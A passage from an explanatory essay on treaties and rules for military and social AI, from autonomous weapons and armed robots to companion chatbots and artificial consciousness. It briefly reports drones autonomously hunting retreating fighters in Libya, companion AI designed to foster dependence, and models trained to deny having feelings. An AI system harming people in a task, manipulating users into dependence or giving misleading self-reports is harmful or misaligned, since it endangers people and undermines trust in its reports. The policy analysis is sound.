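The Mine Ban Treaty also suggests a way around the consensus rule. Governments wrote it outside the 1980 convention after talks there produced only weak limits, and members have since destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and five members that border Russia have recently left. Reuters reports that some observers want states to prepare a similar process for autonomous weapons. South Africa, which supports negotiations, has warned against moving them outside the convention. A separate treaty would probably make the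 weapons less respectable but leave their main producers free to build them.

### The ban on blinding lasers

Supporters of an early ban often cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. When Sweden and Switzerland proposed in 1986 to declare laser attacks on people illegal, most governments thought such weapons were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996). By 1995, a Chinese company was advertising a portable laser that could injure an enemy's eyes, and the US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted one that could blind people up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck, an ICRC lawyer, thinks these products helped the campaign because governments could no longer dismiss the danger as remote.

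At an expert meeting in January 1995, only the United States opposed any protocol. Human Rights Watch published a report on American laser weapons in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Defense Department in July. On 1 September the department changed its policy. Six weeks later the convention's members adopted the protocol, with a definition based largely on the new American wording.

The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) bans the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if that is only one of their combat functions. France had understood "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any laser with a second purpose, so the ICRC persuaded delegates to state that blinding could be one function among several. Armies could keep lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs.

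Ten countries also wanted to ban production. Four objected that a ban would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate, so the protocol does not ban production and has no inspectors.

The ICRC and Human Rights Watch treat the protocol as proof that early bans work. It does show that governments can ban a weapon before any army has used it in battle, which Doswald-Beck says had not happened since the St Petersburg Declaration outlawed small exploding bullets in 1868. It is weaker evidence that a ban can restrain a government that badly wants a weapon. Blinding soldiers was only one narrow use of lasers, while autonomy could improve many kinds of weapon.

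It is also largely too late to act before autonomous weapons are used. Russell cites a UN report that Turkish-made Kargu drones autonomously hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. But the laser protocol's wording is still a useful model. It bans weapons designed to do one particular thing to people without restricting the rest of the technology, as the ICRC's proposal would.

### What robot makers promised

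In October 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers, including the Chinese firm Unitree, promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or help anyone else do so. They also said they would review customers' plans where possible. They did not object to existing military technology.

The promise cannot control how a robot is used after it is sold. In 2024 the Chinese army showed a four-legged robot that looked much like a Unitree model and carried a rifle on its back. Unitree said it did not sell to the army. That may be true, because a buyer can resell a robot and someone else can fit the gun.

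Newer companies never made the promise. Foundation, a San Francisco start-up, is developing a humanoid called Phantom for soldiers as well as factories, and reportedly sent two to Ukraine for trials in early 2026. A humanoid could use doors, vehicles and weapons made for people. But for most attacks a flying drone is cheaper and faster, and a humanoid can fall over, so there is little reason for a weapons treaty to single out humanoids.

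### Machines that pass for people

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale proposed in *New Laws of Robotics* (2020) that robots and AI "should not counterfeit humanity". The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a similar case in 2023, comparing fake people to fake money. Many forged banknotes make people doubt real ones, and convincing artificial people could damage trust between strangers in the same way.

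A 1929 treaty requires its members to make counterfeiting money a crime, including counterfeiting foreign currency, and to help each other catch offenders. This approach suits the problem better than a system of inspectors, because anyone who receives a fake can report it. But while every government wants to protect its currency, some use fake online identities for propaganda or police work and might want an exception if a similar treaty covered them.

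The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems so that people who deal with them directly know they are talking to AI. The duty does not apply where this is already obvious, or to some legally authorised police systems. Regulators can check a public service by using it, but they will have much more trouble with a fraudster who imitates a relative's voice from abroad.

Pasquale's rule against imitating humans could go further than the EU's disclosure rule. A robot with a lifelike face and voice may affect people as a person would, even if it discloses that it is a machine. Banning all such imitation would also restrict harmless uses, such as robot actors and training dummies for nurses. Disclosure is easier to defend where the harm is deception, but it does little for someone who depends on a companion they know is artificial.

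### Companions that foster dependence

China's rules for this problem took effect in July 2026 and cover AI services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft published in December 2025 barred companies from making addiction or the replacement of human contact a design goal. It also required them to remind users after two hours of continuous use that they were talking to AI, to watch for signs of dependence, and to have a person take over when a user threatened suicide.

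A regulator can easily check whether a two-hour reminder appears, but would have much more difficulty telling whether a company has deliberately encouraged dependence, because friendliness and a good memory make a companion both more useful and more habit-forming. Internal documents and experiments on users would be better evidence than the product. Monitoring users' emotions means collecting very private information, which a government or company could misuse.

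The evidence of harm is still limited. In a four-week trial with 981 people in 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI found that the heaviest chatbot users reported more loneliness and dependence. Heavy use may have caused the loneliness, but lonely people may also have used the chatbot more.

Tobacco control is the nearest precedent among treaties. Like the harm feared from companion robots, tobacco's harm builds slowly and comes from a legal product whose makers profit from dependence. Under a WHO convention adopted in 2003, members restrict advertising, require health warnings and report on their own progress. However, the medical case against smoking was overwhelming by then, whereas companion robots may help some lonely people. For now, this difference supports national rules and shared research more than a treaty.

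### Machines that might be conscious

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed in 2021 that governments ban, until 2050, research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He fears that developers could create suffering without recognising it. If a program could suffer, someone might run a million copies of it. Metzinger thinks preventing suffering on this scale should come before any benefits of the research.

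Nobody could reliably detect a breach of this ban. A language model learns from human writing, so it can produce convincing descriptions of pain whether or not it feels any, and a developer can train it to deny having feelings. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew up a list of possible signs of consciousness, based on scientific theories. They examined how systems work and put little weight on the systems' self-reports. Their method is more careful than relying on those reports, but the theories disagree, and none has been confirmed.

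The words "knowingly risks" cause another difficulty, because a company could comply by avoiding research into whether its systems might suffer. A broad reading would close that loophole, but it could halt much ordinary AI work if one of the simpler theories of consciousness is right. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, in which case the ban would prevent no suffering. Metzinger can answer that Seth's view is also unproven, and that a mistake could cause suffering on an enormous scale.

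Embryo research offers a partial model. Many countries have forbidden scientists to grow human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Because nobody can measure an embryo's moral status, these countries use a time limit that is easy to check. AI has no equally clear limit, though governments could restrict particular designs if more scientists agreed on the warning signs.

WHO's review of each smallpox research project suggests a milder measure. A committee could not review every AI project, but it could require the few largest developers to explain what signs of suffering they look for and what they would do if they found any.
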